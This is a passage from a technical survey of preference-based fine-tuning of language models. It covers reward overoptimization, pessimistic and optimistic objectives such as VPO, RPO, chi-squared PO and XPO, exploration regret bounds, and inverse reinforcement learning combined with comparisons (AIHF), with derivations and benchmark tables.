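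Suppose a prompt has a huge number of responses, all equally likely under the reference policy and all with a true reward of 0. The estimated rewards have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The trained policy has an average estimated reward of 1 at a temperature of $\beta=1$ and 2 at $\beta=0.5$. Its average true reward is 0 in both cases, so it has moved away from the reference policy without gaining any true reward. Its regret, including the penalty, is 0.5 at $\beta=1$ and 1 at $\beta=0.5$. Researchers call this *overoptimization*.

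### Pessimism for fixed data, optimism for new data

The standard ways to handle doubt about the reward depend on whether more data will arrive. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish offline learning, which has only a static dataset, from online learning, where the learner's choices determine what it observes next.

*Pessimism* and *optimism* both start from the set of rewards that fit the data almost as well as the maximum-likelihood reward. Pessimism scores each policy by its lowest value under any reward in this set, and optimism uses the highest. Pessimism makes sense when the data is fixed, because no new data will correct an overrated response. If people will judge the policy's next responses, optimism makes sense because trying an uncertain response either gives a good result or shows that the estimate was too high.

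Finding the lowest or highest value in such a set is impractical for a large neural network. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid the search by adding the value of the best policy to the objective for the reward. Their method, VPO, is the first of the four ways in which joint estimation can differ from the two-stage pipeline. Write $V(r)=\max_\pi J_r(\pi)$ for the highest penalised objective attainable if $r$ were the true reward. The two versions are

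$$\underbrace{\max_r\;\ell(r)-\alpha V(r)}_{\text{pessimism}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\max_r\;\ell(r)+\alpha V(r)}_{\text{optimism}},$$

where $\alpha>0$ sets how much the value counts against the fit to the comparisons.

### Why the objective needs a calibration policy

As written, neither problem has a solution, because adding a constant to every reward changes $V(r)$ but not the likelihood. Cen and colleagues therefore consider only rewards whose average is zero under a fixed *calibration policy*, $\pi_{\rm cal}$. Value then measures improvement over the calibration policy's responses.

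The effect is strongest where there is little data. In the earlier example, B has a true reward of 1 and A and C have 0, thousands of people compare A with B, and the only person to compare B with C chooses C. Maximum likelihood makes C's reward as high as the model allows. We then add the pessimistic term, with $\beta=1$ and a uniform distribution as both the reference and calibration policies. With $\alpha=1$, C's estimated reward is only 0.85 above B's, and the policy gives C 63% of the time. With $\alpha=5$, the gap is 0.04 and the policy gives C 43% of the time. The best policy gives C 21% of the time, so the pessimistic term reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The estimated gap between A and B hardly changes, because thousands of comparisons support it.

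### The DPO loss plus one term

The objective still looks hard to use, since computing $V(r)$ means finding the best policy for every candidate reward. The implied reward removes this difficulty. For a single prompt, $V(r)=\beta\log Z_r(x)$, and the formula behind DPO gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}+V(r).$$

Averaging both sides over responses from the calibration policy makes the left-hand side zero, which leaves

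$$V(r)=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm cal}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A reward therefore promises a high value when its best policy moves probability away from the calibration responses. Substituting this into the pessimistic objective, reversing the sign and dropping a constant gives

$$\min_\pi\;n\,\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi)-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\rm cal}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

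This is the DPO loss with an added term that favors keeping the calibration responses likely. In the optimistic version, the second term has a plus sign, which pushes the policy away from those responses.

The developer chooses the calibration policy. If they choose the reference policy, the extra term is a KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one, the reverse of the usual order. If they choose the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset, the term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating those responses.

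*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows how the supervised version handles a response nobody has compared. It adapts an example from Xu and colleagues in which the only data is one choice of the first of three responses over the second. Under DPO, the policies (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0) are equally good solutions. Adding the supervised term leaves (1, 0, 0) as the only solution. The first response is the best in this example, but the term would have favoured the second just as strongly if the person had chosen it.

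### The supervised loss as an adversary

Liu and colleagues reached the same loss by a different route. They imagine an adversary who, for each policy, picks a reward that fits the comparisons reasonably well but makes the policy look bad relative to a baseline policy $\pi_{\rm base}$. The best policy against this adversary solves

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{-\ell(r)+\alpha\big(J_r(\pi)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm base}}[r(x,y)]\big)\Big\}.$$

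The baseline has the same role as Cen and colleagues' calibration policy. If we instead choose the reward first, the best policy for it has the familiar closed form, and the problem reduces to the DPO loss plus a supervised loss on baseline responses. Liu and colleagues call the result *regularized preference optimization* (RPO).

Reversing the order is valid if mixing two candidate rewards always gives another candidate that does at least as well for the adversary. This holds for linear rewards, because any weighted average of two linear rewards is also linear. It usually fails for neural networks of a fixed size, which may be unable to represent the average of two networks' outputs. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without a condition of this kind, the combined loss can lose its protection against poor coverage. The theory therefore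 supports the supervised term most clearly for simple models, although developers use the term with large ones.

When the condition holds, Liu and colleagues bound how far RPO's expected reward falls short of that of any chosen policy $\pi$. Leaving out constants, and with $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt n$ and $\beta=1/\sqrt n$, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big[(1+e^{R})^2(C^2+1)\sqrt{\log N}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})\Big].$$

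Here $R$ is the largest possible reward and $N$ is the number of distinguishable rewards in the class. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio, over all candidate rewards, of the average error in the reward gap between $\pi$ and the baseline to the typical error on the compared pairs. The data must therefore be informative about $\pi$ and the baseline, but need not be informative about every policy.

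Cen and colleagues prove a $1/\sqrt n$ rate for VPO's regret, including the penalty, when rewards are linear and $\alpha=\sqrt n$. Their bound depends on how well the data covers the best policy and on how far the learned policy's average features lie from the calibration policy's in poorly covered directions. It can therefore be large even when the data covers the best policy well, if the learned policy is far from the calibration policy in those directions.

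### Early experiments

In 2024, Liu and colleagues trained two families of Zephyr chat models, each with around 7 billion parameters, using DPO and RPO on the same data. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for one family and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so chance could easily shift it by four percentage points. During training, the probability of the preferred responses stayed notably higher under RPO, whose extra term directly rewards that probability.

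Cen and colleagues tested pessimistic VPO on multiple-choice science questions, pairing each correct answer with three wrong ones. DPO's accuracy fell substantially after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady. They also tested the optimistic version over three rounds of training. A separate model judged new responses between rounds. The table compares both methods with DPO on two benchmarks. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 gives the percentage of answers preferred to GPT-4's, adjusted for length.

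| Experiment | Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (Mistral), fixed data | Starting model | 5.09 | 7.2% |
| | DPO | 7.28 | 21.2% |
| | RPO | 7.38 | 23.3% |
| Zephyr (Gemma), fixed data | Starting model | 7.27 | 8.4% |
| | DPO | 7.69 | 15.4% |
| | RPO | 7.92 | 15.5% |
| Zephyr (Mistral), after three rounds | Starting model | 5.30 | 8.0% |
| | DPO | 7.46 | 22.2% |
| | Optimistic VPO | 7.61 | 22.2% |

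The gains over DPO are small compared with DPO's own gain over the starting model. VPO's best AlpacaEval score, 22.5%, came after its first round, so the later rounds show no clear benefit from exploration on that benchmark. The DPO figures in the last comparison come from another group's experiments, which makes small differences harder to interpret. The effect of exploration was clearer in Cen and colleagues' simulation with ten possible responses, where optimistic VPO accumulated slightly more regret than plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 rounds but less in the long run.

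### A penalty that tracks reward error

Huang and colleagues change the penalty itself. Let $\Delta(x,y)$ be the error in the estimated reward, after removing any prompt-only term. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) bounds the average error on a policy's responses:

$$\big|\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\Delta]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}[\Delta^2]},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

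If the compared responses come from the reference policy, more comparisons shrink the second factor. The first factor, $C^\pi$, measures how much larger the error can become when the policy changes. It equals one plus twice the *chi-squared divergence* from the reference policy, so penalizing that divergence also penalizes exposure to reward errors.

The KL divergence is a poor substitute for $C^\pi$ because it contains the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 1% and scales down the rest in proportion. The KL divergence is only 0.08, but $C^\pi$ is about 101, so the typical reward error could be ten times larger than for the reference policy.

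*Chi-squared preference optimization* ($\chi$PO) uses both penalties at once. Writing $z$ for the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)$, the combined penalty averages $\tfrac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$ over the reference policy's responses. The derivative of this function is $z+\log z$, so the reward of the best policy satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,(z+\log z)+\text{a term that depends only on }x.$$

The method is DPO with $z+\log z$ in place of $\log z$, plus a limit on the size of the implied reward gaps. The logarithm is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, where this formula no longer holds.

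For the first three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta=1$, the best policy is (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) under the combined penalty and (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) under KL alone. The combined penalty is stronger at the same $\beta$, so $\chi$PO may need a lower value. The combined penalty also limits large changes in probability more tightly. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by up to 22,000 under a KL penalty, but only by roughly 10 under the combined penalty.

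For a fixed range of rewards, Huang and colleagues prove that $\chi$PO's expected reward falls short of any policy $\pi$'s by at most order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi\log N_\Pi}{n}},$$

where $N_\Pi$ is the number of policies in the class. Only the comparison policy needs good coverage. The policy class must contain the best policy under the new penalty, but it doesn't have to satisfy the convexity condition behind RPO. A practical difficulty is that the right $\beta$ depends on $C^\pi$, which the developer doesn't know. A choice that ignores it gives a weaker guarantee, with $C^\pi$ outside the square root.

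### A bonus for exploration

When new comparisons keep arriving, the problem becomes too much caution. *Online DPO* samples two responses from the current policy, has them compared, and retrains on all the comparisons collected so far. It may never find the best response if the reference policy almost never produces it.

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) study a prompt with just two responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy and prove that, with constant probability, online DPO's regret (including the penalty) stays above 1/8 for the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. At $\beta=0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds.

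Their method, XPO, compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. It then minimises

$$n\,\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ are the reference policy's responses. The extra term lowers the probability of familiar responses and so leaves more for unfamiliar ones. Apart from the scaling of $\alpha$, it is the optimistic VPO loss with the reference policy as the calibration policy.

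The guarantee for XPO depends on *coverability*, which measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover every policy in the class. With two responses, a distribution that gives each equal probability covers any policy to within a factor of 2, even if the reference policy gives one of them a probability of one in a million. After $T$ rounds, the regret of XPO's best policy so far is at most of order $\sqrt{C_{\rm cov}\log N_\Pi/T}$, where $C_{\rm cov}$ is the coverability coefficient. The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, but it does contain $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of rewards. The theorem also assumes that the loss can be minimised, which becomes harder as $\beta$ falls. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO without a bonus while using significantly fewer comparisons.

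### When a bonus helps and when it misleads

Wu and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can make a bonus unnecessary. Their method, *greedy sampling*, fits the reward by maximum likelihood each round, then uses the best policy for the penalised objective without adjusting the reward for doubt. This policy still samples varied responses, unlike the greedy policy described earlier. They prove that total regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\log T$, much more slowly than the $\sqrt T$ of VPO and XPO.

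The result relies on the limit, described earlier, on how far the best policy can move from the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate policy gives each response at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its reference probability, so the learner keeps sampling every response. This minimum is 37% of the reference probability at $\beta=1$, but less than one part in 20,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Wu and colleagues' bound for general preferences therefore contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, the bound guarantees little until well over 22,000 rounds have passed, so it does not rule out the early failures that Xie and colleagues describe.

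In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) argue that the standard bonuses can also direct comparisons to the wrong pairs. In their first example, $a_0$ has a reward of 1, while $a_1$ and $a_2$ have rewards of 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the calibration policy mostly gives $a_0$. If the first comparison is between $a_1$ and $a_2$, the optimistic objective favours both, because their rewards relative to $a_0$ are still uncertain. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, so it keeps comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$, which gives no information about $a_0$. With probability at least 16%, regret stays above 1/2 for $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the model allows. That is about 11,000 rounds when $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

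Drawing one response from the reference policy, as XPO does, fixes this example but can fail in another. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a response with a reward of 0, while two rare responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Both rare responses beat the common one almost every time, so the comparisons barely show which of the two is better. Li and Yan prove that if the reference policy is poor enough, regret can stay above 0.01 for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range. Their proof guarantees this with a probability of only 1/64, so it shows that slow learning is possible but not that it is typical.

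One proposal is to use the latest policy as the calibration policy and compare its responses with the next policy's. The standard of comparison then rises as the policy improves, so the outcomes stay informative. For a single prompt with a finite number of responses, total regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with no exponential factors, which is close to $\sqrt T$ when $\beta$ is small.

The table compares the four guarantees, all of which count the penalty.

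| Method | Responses compared | Growth of total regret | Bound grows exponentially with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues | Current and reference policies | $\log T$ | $1/\beta$ |
| VPO, Cen and colleagues | Both from the current policy | $\sqrt T$ | Reward range and its ratio to $\beta$ |
| XPO, Xie and colleagues | Current and reference policies | $\sqrt T$ | Reward range |
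| Moving calibration, Li and Yan | Current and previous policies | $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ | Neither |

The results are compatible because they focus on different conditions. Greedy sampling is enough when the penalty is strong relative to the range of rewards and there are many rounds. When the penalty is weak and the reference policy rarely gives good responses, deliberate exploration can require far fewer comparisons if it compares the right pairs. Li and Yan cite penalties of 0.01 to 0.02 for Ouyang and colleagues' model, which would be weak if its rewards ranged over about 1. However, these bounds describe worst cases, and training needs much less exploration when the reference policy already gives good responses fairly often.

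With fixed data, too, the coverage needed depends on whether the measure of performance includes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues include the penalty and hold $\beta$ fixed, so no candidate policy can move far from the reference. They obtain a $1/n$ rate without pessimism when the data covers the best policy. Huang and colleagues measure expected reward alone and say that DPO needs data covering every policy. To approach the highest reward, DPO has to lower $\beta$ as the data grows, which lets the policy move to responses that the data doesn't cover.

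### Learning from human actions

Doubt about the reward also matters when the data records what people do and contains no comparisons. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study a person who acts repeatedly in a changing environment. They borrow the *dynamic discrete choice* model from economics, in which the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')].$$

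Here $Q$ is the total value the person attaches to an action, $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, and $\gamma$ measures the person's foresight, from 0 (considers only the current step) to 1 (values the future fully).

The method first estimates the choice probabilities by maximum likelihood, which also gives the values $Q$ up to a constant in each state. It then subtracts the discounted value of the next state from $Q$ to recover the reward. For example, if a person goes right 73% of the time and left otherwise, the value of going right is 1 higher than that of going left. Suppose that the state on the right is worth 1.5 more and $\gamma=0.8$. The future then adds 1.2 to the value of going right, so the immediate reward for going right must be 0.2 lower. With $\gamma=0$, the same choices would imply a reward 1 higher, so we need to know how far ahead the person looks to recover the reward.

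In the third step, the method plans backwards from the end of the task and lowers the estimated value of actions that the data covers poorly. Because of this pessimism, the data only has to cover the best policy. With linear models, the guarantee depends on coverage and the number of features in nearly the same way as if the rewards were visible. The squared error in the choice probabilities falls as $1/n$, but the corresponding bound for the values contains a factor of $e^{2H}$ for a task with $H$ steps, so long tasks may need far more data.

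To fix the unknown constants, the method assumes that one known action has a value of zero in every state. If this is false, the recovered reward differs from the true one by potential shaping with factor $\gamma$. The planner values all steps equally, so this difference is harmless when $\gamma=1$ but can lead to the wrong policy when $\gamma$ is smaller. At $\gamma=0$, for example, the person never looks ahead, so their choices show which action they prefer in each state but not which states they would rather be in.

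This method learns both a reward and a policy, but it isn't joint estimation because each step has its own objective. Doubt about the reward affects the plan, but planning never changes the estimated reward.

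## How are demonstrations and comparisons fitted together?

A demonstration, such as a courteous email, is also a choice among all the responses the person could have written, so it contains some information about their rewards. The two-stage pipeline uses demonstrations only to train the reference policy, then fits the reward to comparisons alone. Fitting a single reward to both makes the likelihood depend on the policy, and the joint estimate can differ from the pipeline's.

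### Learning a reward from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to a reward that could have produced it. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, assume that an expert follows the best policy for an unknown reward, and look for the reward that makes the expert's behaviour most probable. For $m$ demonstrations, each a single response, the problem is

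$$\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\sum_{j=1}^m\log\pi_r(y_j\mid x_j)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\pi_r=\arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi).$$

Their paper covers tasks with many steps and uses an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the log-probability of a demonstration contains $\log Z_r(x)$, the logarithm of a sum over every possible response, whereas the likelihood of a comparison includes only two rewards. The dynamic-choice method described earlier uses the same model of behaviour, but it estimates the choice probabilities first and then the reward.

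If the reward can be any function, this approach gives the same policy as ordinary imitation. As in the derivation of DPO, the constraint linking the policy to the reward then excludes no policy, so the best fit matches the frequencies in the demonstrations. Suppose 80 of 100 people write response A and the other 20 write B. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, the estimated reward gap is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and the policy produces A 80% of the time.

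A restricted reward class can give a different policy. For rewards that are linear in known features, Zeng and colleagues (2022) prove that their problem is the mathematical dual of *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, an older method that finds the most random policy whose average features match those of the demonstrations. If the only features were an email's length and its number of apologies, the policy's emails would have the same average length and number of apologies as the human ones, but would otherwise be as varied as possible. The linear problem is also concave, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global maximum.

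Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that inverse reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation. They cite a result that imitation errors can grow with the square of a task's length, because an early mistake leads to situations that the demonstrations don't cover. They also cite a newer analysis in which performance does not deteriorate on long tasks if imitation training exactly minimises its loss.

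The experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained to imitate the UltraChat dialogues. Inverse reinforcement learning on UltraChat raised the model's MT-Bench score from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. The comparison method was SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which applies the DPO loss to pairs made of a demonstration and the model's own response. With SPIN, the score was 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second. Imitation already maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, so the gain from inverse reinforcement learning must come from the limits of the networks or from the way training works in practice.

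### The joint gradient and the alternating algorithm

Li and colleagues call their joint method *Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback* (AIHF). It maximises the objective introduced earlier, $w\sum_j\log\pi_r(y_j\mid x_j)+\ell(r)$, which adds the log-likelihood of the comparisons to that of the demonstrations.

With $w=1$, each demonstration and each comparison counts as one observation. Researchers had combined the two kinds of data before AIHF, in Atari games in 2018 and in robotics with rewards linear in hand-picked features. AIHF allows the reward to be a neural network.

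The comparison term is easy to differentiate because it contains the reward directly. The demonstration term looks harder, since changing the reward also changes the best policy. But the derivative of the logarithm of a sum is a weighted average of the derivatives of its terms. Here each response $y'$ has a weight of $\pi_{\rm ref}(y'\mid x)e^{r(x,y')/\beta}/Z_r(x)$, which is exactly its probability under $\pi_r$. The gradient is therefore

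$$\nabla\log\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac1\beta\Big[\nabla r(x,y)-\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_r}\nabla r(x,y')\Big].$$

A step along this gradient raises the reward of the human text and lowers the reward of the policy's own text. If the policy already writes as people do, the two effects cancel on average. In the example with 80 demonstrations of A, a policy that generates A with probability $p$ produces an average gradient of $(0.8-p)/\beta$ for A's reward, which is zero at $p=0.8$.

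Li and colleagues' paper omits the factor $1/\beta$ from its main statement of the gradient but includes it in the proof. A developer can absorb the factor into the weight $w$, but this changes what $w$ means. At $\beta=0.1$, using $w=1$ without the factor gives each demonstration only a tenth of the weight it has in the likelihood.

The exact gradient needs responses from the best policy for the current reward, and finding that policy after every small change to the reward would be expensive. The algorithm uses the latest policy instead and repeats four steps:

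1. Improve the policy for the current reward, for example with PPO.
2. Pick a demonstration and sample a response from the improved policy.
3. Pick a comparison.
4. Change the reward model's parameters in the direction
$$w\big[\nabla r(\text{demonstration})-\nabla r(\text{policy's response})\big]+\sigma(r_l-r_w)\big[\nabla r_w-\nabla r_l\big],$$
where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

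This works if the policy adapts faster than the reward changes. For $K$ rounds with a reward step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, Li and colleagues prove that two quantities, averaged over the rounds, are of order $1/\sqrt K$: the squared length of the gradient, and the largest difference in log-probability between the current policy and the best policy for the current reward. Running 100 times as many rounds reduces both bounds by a factor of ten.

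The theorem covers a policy update computed exactly from the value of each action, which PPO only approximates. It also assumes that the task can return to any of its states, which isn't true of text generation, where the text only gets longer. When the reward is a neural network, the algorithm may settle at a point that isn't the best fit. This can't happen with linear rewards, because both terms of the likelihood are then concave.

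### How much a demonstration tells us

The convergence theorem is about optimisation, so $K$ counts training rounds and the bound doesn't say how much data is needed. For that, the large-sample formula for expected regret with the penalty can include demonstrations. With linear rewards, each demonstration adds information of $\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\phi]/\beta^2$ about the reward weights. This equals $G/\beta$, where $G$ is the matrix that measures how reward errors affect the policy. If $m$ demonstrations and $n$ comparisons come from the assumed models, and each observation counts once, the expected regret is about

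$$\frac12\,\mathrm{tr}\Big[G\Big(\frac m\beta G+nI\Big)^{-1}\Big].$$

With demonstrations alone, the regret simplifies to $\beta d/(2m)$ for $d$ features and $m$ demonstrations. Demonstrations are therefore informative in exactly the directions that matter for the policy, while comparisons are informative wherever the compared responses differ. At $\beta=0.1$, 100,000 demonstrations and 4,096 features would give a regret of about 0.002.

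This calculation is optimistic because it assumes people write demonstrations according to the best policy for the developer's chosen $\beta$ and reference policy. If they don't, more demonstrations make the estimate more precise without making it correct.

### Pooling the data or multiplying the odds

Suppose, besides the 100 people who write a response, another 10 compare A with B and 6 of them prefer A. Let $\beta=1$. The two-stage pipeline first trains a reference policy on the demonstrations, which gives A odds of 4 to 1. The comparisons give A odds of 1.5 to 1. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies these odds, so the final odds are 6 to 1 and the probability of A is 0.86.

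The joint method, starting from a uniform reference policy, looks for one probability $p$ that explains both datasets. The gradient is zero when

$$100(0.8-p)+10(0.6-p)=0,$$

so $p=86/110=0.78$. This pools the data as if all 110 people had made the same kind of choice.

With more than two responses, Li and colleagues show that the joint policy satisfies

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\text{demonstrations of }y+\text{comparisons won by }y}{m+\sum_{y'\ne y}n_{yy'}/\big(\pi(y)+\pi(y')\big)},$$

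where $n_{yy'}$ is the number of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$. The fraction $1/(\pi(y)+\pi(y'))$ is the average number of free choices it would take for someone to pick one of these two responses.

They argue that pooling is more reliable, especially when one dataset is much smaller than the other. The example supports this, since changing the number of people who preferred A from 5 to 7 out of 10 would have moved the pipeline's probability for A from 0.80 to 0.90, but the joint estimate only from 0.77 to 0.79. In one of their own examples, two responses are equally good and the demonstrations split 50 to 50, but the comparisons favor the first response 6 to 4 by chance. The pipeline produces the first response 60% of the time, and the joint method produces it 51% of the time.

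Pooling can also help with responses that nobody has demonstrated. Li and colleagues simulate 50 responses, with demonstrations of roughly the first 45 and comparisons of every pair. Imitation gives the undemonstrated responses zero probability, which multiplying by a reward can't change. The joint method can give them positive probability because the comparisons link them to the demonstrated ones. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, so in practice the pipeline's problem would be very small probabilities.

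### Is pooling better?

In these examples, a policy is judged by how closely it reproduces the probabilities of human choices. The pipeline instead starts from the demonstrations and uses the comparisons to improve on them.

Answering as people do and maximising the penalised objective are different goals, even with unlimited data. Suppose 80% of people write A and 80% prefer A to B. The joint method gives A 80% of the time, which is right for the first goal. The pipeline multiplies the odds of 4 from the demonstrations by the odds of 4 from the comparisons, so it gives A 94% of the time. With the imitation policy as the reference, 94% maximises the penalised objective by definition, and the joint policy has a regret of 0.11. Pooling the data reduces random error for the first goal but doesn't achieve the second.

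The second goal makes sense when people judge better than they write. A labeller may recognise an excellent explanation that they couldn't have written, and pooling demonstrations with comparisons would then pull the policy back towards the writers' standard.

Even for the first goal, pooling is justified only if writing and judging follow the same model of choice. In the original example they plausibly do, because if the true share were 80%, six or fewer of ten people would choose A about 12% of the time. If 60 of 100 comparisons favored A instead, chance would not explain the gap well. The pooled estimate would then be 140/200, or 0.70, which matches neither the writers' 80% nor the judges' 60%.

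One way to reconcile such data is to assume that people write less randomly than they judge. A reward gap of $\log1.5=0.41$ explains the comparisons, and it also explains the demonstrations if the writers' temperature is $0.41/1.39=0.29$. Comparisons alone contain no information about a temperature, but the two datasets together can reveal the writers' temperature if the reference policy is correct. This temperature needn't equal the $\beta$ the developer wants for the trained policy.

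Li and colleagues' pooling formula avoids this complication by dividing the reward gaps by $\beta$ in the comparison model too. If the comparisons instead follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and $\beta=0.1$, the joint estimate for the original example is barely above 0.80, because each demonstration has far more influence than each comparison.

The pooling formula also relies on a uniform reference policy, but developers usually start from a model already trained on the demonstrations. In the example, that reference policy gives A 80% of the time with no reward, so the demonstrations push the reward gap towards zero. With $\beta=1$, the joint policy then gives A 81% of the time. The demonstrations count twice, once through the reference policy and once through the likelihood. Starting from such a model is closer to how Li and colleagues trained their language models, so their experiments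 don't directly test the formula.

### The direct and self-play versions

The direct method works for the joint objective too. Replacing the reward by the policy's implied reward turns the comparison term into the DPO objective. In the demonstration term, $\pi_r$ simply becomes the policy itself. With the sign reversed, *Direct AIHF* minimises

$$n\,\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi)-w\sum_{j=1}^m\log\pi(y_j\mid x_j).$$

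If the reward and policy classes match and optimisation is exact, the direct version gives the same policy as full AIHF, by the same argument as for comparisons alone. Adding demonstrations makes the joint estimate differ from the two-stage pipeline's, but not from the direct version's.

This is also the RPO loss of Liu and colleagues, but there the supervised term implements pessimism about the reward, while in AIHF it is the likelihood of additional data. The first interpretation suggests that the term's weight should depend on how uncertain the reward is, and the second that it should be proportional to the number of demonstrations.

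*Self-Play AIHF* converts the demonstrations into comparisons by pairing each one with a response from the current policy and labeling the demonstration as preferred. It then applies the DPO loss to both these pairs and the real comparisons. Zeng and colleagues (2026) make a similar change to the alternating algorithm, replacing the plain difference in rewards with a logistic loss because the difference can grow without limit.

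The change affects the answer in the earlier case, where 80% of people write A and there are no real comparisons. If the policy gives A with probability $p$, a demonstration of A is paired with a policy response of B with frequency $0.8(1-p)$, and a demonstration of B is paired with a policy response of A with frequency $0.2p$. The odds that A is the preferred response are then $4(1-p)/p$. With a fixed uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, training is in balance when these odds equal the policy's own odds, $p/(1-p)$, which happens at $p=2/3$, well below the 80% in the demonstrations. As the policy becomes more like the writers, the preference for A in the constructed pairs weakens, so the fitted reward gap shrinks.

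At $\beta=0.1$ the balance is at 78%, so the distortion is small when the penalty is weak. SPIN avoids the distortion by using the previous round's policy as the new reference, which moves the balance to exactly 80%.

### What the experiments compare

Li and colleagues first trained Pythia language models of 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used 10,000 of the preferred responses as demonstrations. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the models' responses, and AIHF eventually scored higher than the two-stage pipeline at all three sizes.

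They then trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models on about 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations and 61,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. The last column below shows average accuracy on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics.

| Method | 1B model, 5,000 comparisons | 1B model, 10,000 comparisons | 7B model, benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage pipeline | 0.71 | 0.90 | 61.7% (Zephyr) |
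| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 | 63.2% |
| SPIN, demonstrations only | 0.63 | 0.63 | 60.4% |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 | 64.3% |
| Self-Play AIHF | 0.64 | 0.67 | 64.5% |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 | 64.8% |

The results with the 1B model fit the claim about unequal data. Doubling the comparisons raised the pipeline's score by 0.19 and AIHF's by only 0.02, so AIHF's lead shrank from 0.46 to 0.29. Both gaps are larger than the reported margins, which range from 0.07 to 0.16. But the demonstrations are Anthropic-HH responses that had already won a comparison, and a language model with 52 billion parameters wrote them, so they aren't independent human writing.

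Direct AIHF scored far below full AIHF on the 1B model, although the two objectives have the same solution under ideal conditions. Most of AIHF's advantage on that model must therefore come from its separate reward model and training on fresh responses, or from easier optimisation. Swamy and colleagues found a similar advantage for a separate reward model when training on comparisons alone.

The 7B experiments don't include a matching run of the two-stage pipeline. The model labelled as the RLHF baseline is Zephyr-7B-beta, a public chat model that its developers trained with DPO. AIHF didn't use PPO either, because the researchers' hardware couldn't run it at that size. Instead, the policy generated several responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. A fair test of the demonstrations would repeat this procedure with a reward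 model fitted only to comparisons.

The comparison between DPO and Direct AIHF is cleaner because the two differ mainly in the demonstration term. Direct AIHF's average score was 1.1 points higher. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, was 60.0%, compared with 53.2% for DPO. Averaged over the other five benchmarks, the two methods scored about the same.

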